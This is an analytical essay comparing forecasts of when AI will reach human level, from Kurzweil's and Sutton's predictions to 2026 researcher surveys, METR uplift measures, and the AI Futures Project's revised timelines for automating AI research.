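Kurzweil expected hardware to reach his figure by about 2020, so that forecast is running almost twenty years late. His date for AI itself looks much better. In 1999 he predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge questions a person and a machine by text and tries to tell them apart. He later bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 on it, under rules that give each judge two hours with each candidate. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a version with five-minute conversations, and judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. Fooling a suspicious judge for two hours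 is harder, but the 2029 date no longer looks reckless.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) lists Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, alongside Moravec and Kurzweil as a pioneer of forecasting AI from the brain's computing power. By 2011 Legg had settled on 2028 as the middle of his forecast, and that date also looks reasonable today.

Kurzweil could miss the hardware date by so much and still be roughly right about AI because the $1,000 threshold turned out not to matter much. Companies run their best models in data centres, on machines that cost far more than $1,000, and share each machine among many customers.

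Moravec was partly right about the order in which machines would acquire human abilities. He expected theorem proving to come early, and social interaction and hand-eye coordination to come last. Machines now prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians, and robots still struggle with housework. But chatbots were holding fluent conversations years before any of the famous proofs. He expected machines to be able to do everything people can closer to 2050, which is still too far off to judge.

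### The Go forecast

In his 2015 slides, Sutton predicted that a computer would be world champion at Go in 2025. He got that date by extending the trend in the strength of the best Go programs since 1996. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one.

The trend began in the mid-2000s, when programmers adopted Monte Carlo search. With this method, a program plays out thousands of games from the current position, making largely random moves, and selects moves that tend to lead to a win. A faster computer can play out more games. The programs had improved steadily for a decade, and Sutton's projection assumed that they would continue to do so at the same rate.

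AlphaGo kept the search but added neural networks, including one to suggest promising moves and another to judge who was winning. DeepMind first trained the move-suggesting network on 30 million positions from human games, then improved it through self-play. IBM's profile of Sutton leaves out that important first step and credits AlphaGo's success to millions of games against itself. Without any search, the improved network won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program that simulated 100,000 games before each move. So a large part of the improvement came from a new method, and nobody could have predicted from trends in the old one when the new one would arrive.

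Another slide in Sutton's talk covered the missing idea, deep learning, which had overtaken older methods of recognizing speech and objects in the previous two or three years. Progress on his Go chart had also sped up once before, when programmers switched to Monte Carlo search. Anyone who had extended the slower trend from before that switch would have expected a champion much later than 2025.

In this case, a new idea made the forecast nine years too late. A forecast based on a smooth trend can also be too early, if the goal needs an idea that nobody has yet.

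### Sutton's odds

In 2015 Sutton put the chance of human-level AI at 25% by 2030 and 50% by 2040, and he gave the same odds in 2025. The main obstacle he named in 2015 was that people might destroy themselves first. Amii reported that in 2022 he also put the chance by 2030 at about one in four, and said it would rise dramatically with each later year as computing got cheaper.

He mentioned 2040 again at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. In the Chinese transcript that Yicai published, he calls it the industry's median estimate and says the real date could be ten years earlier or twenty years later. His own median is also 2040, so he may have been describing his own view as well, but he doesn't say so in the transcript.

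His numbers stayed the same between 2015 and 2025, although AI changed enormously. This could mean that he anticipated the progress or that he ignored it.

Repeating a forecast can conceal a change of mind, because time passes. Suppose that in 2015 Sutton had spread his 25% evenly over the fifteen years to 2030. By 2025, about 16.7 percentage points of it would have gone by without human-level AI. The remaining chance by 2030 would be

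(25 − 16.7) / (100 − 16.7) ≈ 10%

He still said 25%, so on this assumption he had become considerably more optimistic about the near future. If he had always put most of that probability in the years just before 2030, he had changed his mind less.

His figure for 2040 is harder to defend. The 2015 odds imply an average chance of 1.9% a year up to 2030 and, if human-level AI hasn't come by then, 4.0% a year over the following decade. A rising chance fits his belief that cheaper computing keeps improving the odds. By 2025, the same 25% covered only five years, or 5.6% a year, while the chance after 2030 was still 4.0%. Nothing in his argument explains why the yearly chance should fall after 2030. If it stayed at 5.6%, the chance of human-level AI by 2040 would be 58%, and the median date would be 2037.

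Sutton seems to have repeated round numbers instead of working them out again. He doesn't think language models lead to human-level AI, so he has a reason not to react to them. He also told Yicai that the industry's reliance on human data over the past eight years had disappointed him. But these views would be a reason to lower his odds for 2030 as the date approached, and he didn't lower them. His forecast hasn't failed, but it is so wide that it could hardly have failed yet. He has changed it too little in response to events for it to count as evidence about how the last decade should change anyone's mind.

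### What researchers say

Researchers as a group have changed their forecasts a great deal. The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues is one of a series that the research group AI Impacts has run since 2016 among people who publish at the main AI conferences. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the year by which the combined answers put the chance that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people at 50%.

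| When researchers answered | 50% chance by | Years ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The date hardly moved in the first six years. The biggest jump came between 2022 and 2023, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. All three changes made the date earlier. Forecasters who expect their next estimate to be earlier should give the earlier date now, so a long run of changes in one direction suggests that they are reacting too slowly. Three changes are too few to be sure of that.

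The strange gap that Grace and colleagues found in 2023 between forecasts for tasks and for occupations has shrunk but not disappeared. Researchers whom AI Impacts asked about every occupation gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do them all by 2098. That is 56 years later than the date given by researchers asked about every task.

The survey's organizers wrote to almost 20,000 addresses and analysed 1,580 replies. They think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where the organizers got their list. Even the newest answers were more than 18 months old when the results appeared in September 2026.

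The news site Cybernews ran a smaller, more recent poll of 103 researchers in October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The poll defined artificial general intelligence as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. About 22% said such a system already exists, another 24% expected one within two years, and 19% expected one in three to five years. Only 4% thought it impossible.

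These answers look far more optimistic than the 2042 median, but the definition is much easier to meet than doing *every* task better and more cheaply than people, and the sample is small. Fifty-two percent of the researchers thought a fundamental breakthrough was still necessary. Since about 66% said that AGI already exists or will come within five years, at least 18% must hold both views. Like Sutton, these researchers must expect somebody to find the missing idea in time, or think that somebody already has.

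### Forecasting from what AI can do

Most forecasters now start from trends in AI rather than from the brain. They measure what AI can do, or how much it helps the people who build it, and extend the trend to a level they consider decisive. They usually forecast when AI research will be automated, because they expect the automated researchers to produce everything else soon afterwards.

The AI Futures Project became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over coding at a leading company in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent within the year. The project's forecasters at first used a measure called the "time horizon" from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR measures how long skilled people take to do various software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, or 80% of the time. The time horizon has doubled every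 few months.

The forecast's endpoint is its weak point, because nobody knows how long a task AI must manage before it can replace a company's programmers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, lowered his requirement from three years to one after a new Claude model impressed him, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). If the length of task AI can manage doubles every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

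In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) therefore preferred a measure called uplift, which is how many times faster programmers at AI companies work with AI than without it. Their simplest version assumes that the extra speed, uplift minus one, keeps doubling at a constant rate. The time left is then

months = *d* × log<sub>2</sub>[(*U*<sub>end</sub> − 1) / (*U*<sub>now</sub> − 1)]

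where *d* is the doubling time, *U*<sub>now</sub> is the present uplift and *U*<sub>end</sub> is the uplift at which a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. Kokotajlo's estimates were a present uplift of 2, a final uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. They give 21 months, or May 2028.

This is Moravec's argument with programmers in place of brains, and its result also depends more on the rate than on the starting point. But the starting point here is very uncertain. METR measured an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, though it thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees estimated their own uplift at about 4.

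| Present uplift | Doubling every 5 months | Doubling every 10 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 | Spring 2029 | Early 2032 |
| 2 | May 2028 | Early 2030 |
| 4 | Autumn 2027 | Autumn 2028 |

The three forecasters combined several methods with their own judgment and reached medians of November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland). The AI Futures Project stresses that its dates assume development goes as fast as technically possible, with no deliberate slowdown. The medians are also very uncertain. Lifland, for example, gave a 10% chance that the milestone would come by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070.

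### A simpler model

The AI Futures Project's main model has 33 parameters. One of them, which controls whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, could move the date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. Partly for that reason, Thomas Kwa of METR built a model with only eight parameters, described in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*.

Kwa assumed that the share of AI research that AI can do, *f*, depends on effective compute:

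*f* / (1 − *f*) = (effective compute / *E*)<sup>*v*</sup>

*E* is the effective compute at which AI can do half the work, and *v* determines how quickly automation increases with effective compute. People do the rest. If AI does its share *f* almost instantly, the same people finish the work 1 / (1 − *f*) times as fast, which is twice as fast when *f* is 50% and a hundred times as fast when it is 99%. Faster research then improves the methods, which raises effective compute again.

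A rough calculation without this feedback shows where the date comes from. Suppose AI could do 40% of the work at the start of 2026, and *v* is 1/3. To reach 99%, the left side has to rise from 0.67 to 99, or about 148-fold, so effective compute has to grow by 148<sup>3</sup>, a little over three million times. Kwa assumed that computing power was growing 2.6-fold a year and methods were improving fivefold a year, so effective compute was growing 13-fold a year. At that rate, AI would reach 99% in just under six years, in late 2031. In his full model, the feedback speeds up progress, but growth in staff and computing slows after 2029 and improvements get harder to find, and the median date is 2032.

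The result is fairly sensitive to *v*, and the rough calculation gives dates from late 2028 to early 2034 across the range Kwa considered plausible. He called his inputs educated guesses and spent about 15 hours on the work. He still concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down. That conclusion is less robust than it sounds, because the models share the assumption that more effective compute will keep increasing automation.

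### The November revisions

The project's forecasters have revised their forecasts in response to events far more than Sutton has. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* reports that Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding slipped to late 2029 during 2025 and Lifland's to early 2032, and that both had moved about a year and a half earlier by April 2026. FutureSearch, whose forecasters had contributed to the original scenario and expected slower progress, moved only from 2032 to 2031. Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) that progress on measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75%.

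On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on eleven weeks at the company. It estimates that Anthropic is now improving its models roughly twice as fast as it used to. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on a broad index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would be speeding up progress about 1.7-fold.

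Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They define this as the point when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human team without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their simple extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speedup by November.

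Lifland's median forecast for the superhuman researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 in three months. Forecasters should change their minds when something they thought very unlikely happens, but the biggest single reason for this change was a report from which Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

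The benchmarks may also exaggerate what AI can do at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used internal figures from Google and OpenAI to estimate the length of real research tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. He got about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for impossible or badly explained tasks. Extrapolations from benchmarks are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Part of the gap arises because METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, whereas an expert who knows the project can work up to ten times as fast.

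If time horizons double every four months, a constant 33-fold gap would delay the forecasts by only about 20 months. More seriously, Naam argues that the gap is growing, because the real tasks OpenAI's models could handle lengthened much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. A few months at one company aren't enough evidence to settle this, but a slower rate would weaken the case for the 2027 forecasts far more than a lower starting point would.

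Others who follow the field closely are less certain than the AI Futures Project. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and warns against treating superintelligence that year as the baseline. Cotra, who now works at METR, said some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). She also called for far more and better evidence. Six years earlier, her median forecast for transformative AI was 2050.

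### Has it arrived?

As of December 2026, AI can do some of the hardest intellectual work. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that in November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked version of the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Other AI systems have solved problems that had been open for decades.

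Progress on ordinary work has also been fast. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025 to test AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, in fields such as architecture, animation and game design. Reviewers decide whether a client would find the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 when it announced the model in November 2026.

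Measured as success divided by failure, as in Kwa's model, the score rose from 0.026 to 0.70, or 27-fold, in about a year. Another 27-fold increase would take the score to 95% by the end of 2027. The history of computer Go is a reason to doubt this extrapolation, which could be too fast or too slow. The remaining projects may be hard for reasons that the completed ones weren't, or a new method may complete them sooner.

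Those who think human-level AI has arrived mostly point to the range of things current systems can do. Chen and colleagues, who made the case in *Nature*, don't require a machine to be perfect or to master every field, since no person does. By that standard, a system that can prove theorems, write software and discuss medieval history has a strong claim to be human-level. That claim is harder to defend if human-level AI means doing roughly the full range of human intellectual work. A system that fails on nearly three in five freelance projects can't do that, and the index covers only jobs that a person can do alone on a computer.

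Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, thinks superintelligence could be a year to 18 months away, but calls AI's abilities "spiky" in NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*. He considers AI already superintelligent in many ways at mathematics, but still sometimes lacking in common sense. A single date for human-level AI doesn't show this unevenness, because AI could automate most work years before it can do the rest.

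Sutton thinks the most important ability AI still lacks is learning from experience. He told Yicai that a baby notices when it can learn nothing more from a toy and moves on to another, and he wants to give machines a similar measure of their own learning and reward them for progress. Today's models have proved famous theorems without this ability, so not everything people call intelligence requires it. It matters more in a job that lasts for months, where an employee learns what a particular client wants and which shortcuts cause trouble. Developers can partly make up for its absence by giving a model written notes from earlier work, but the model may still lack the judgment that a person gains from practice.
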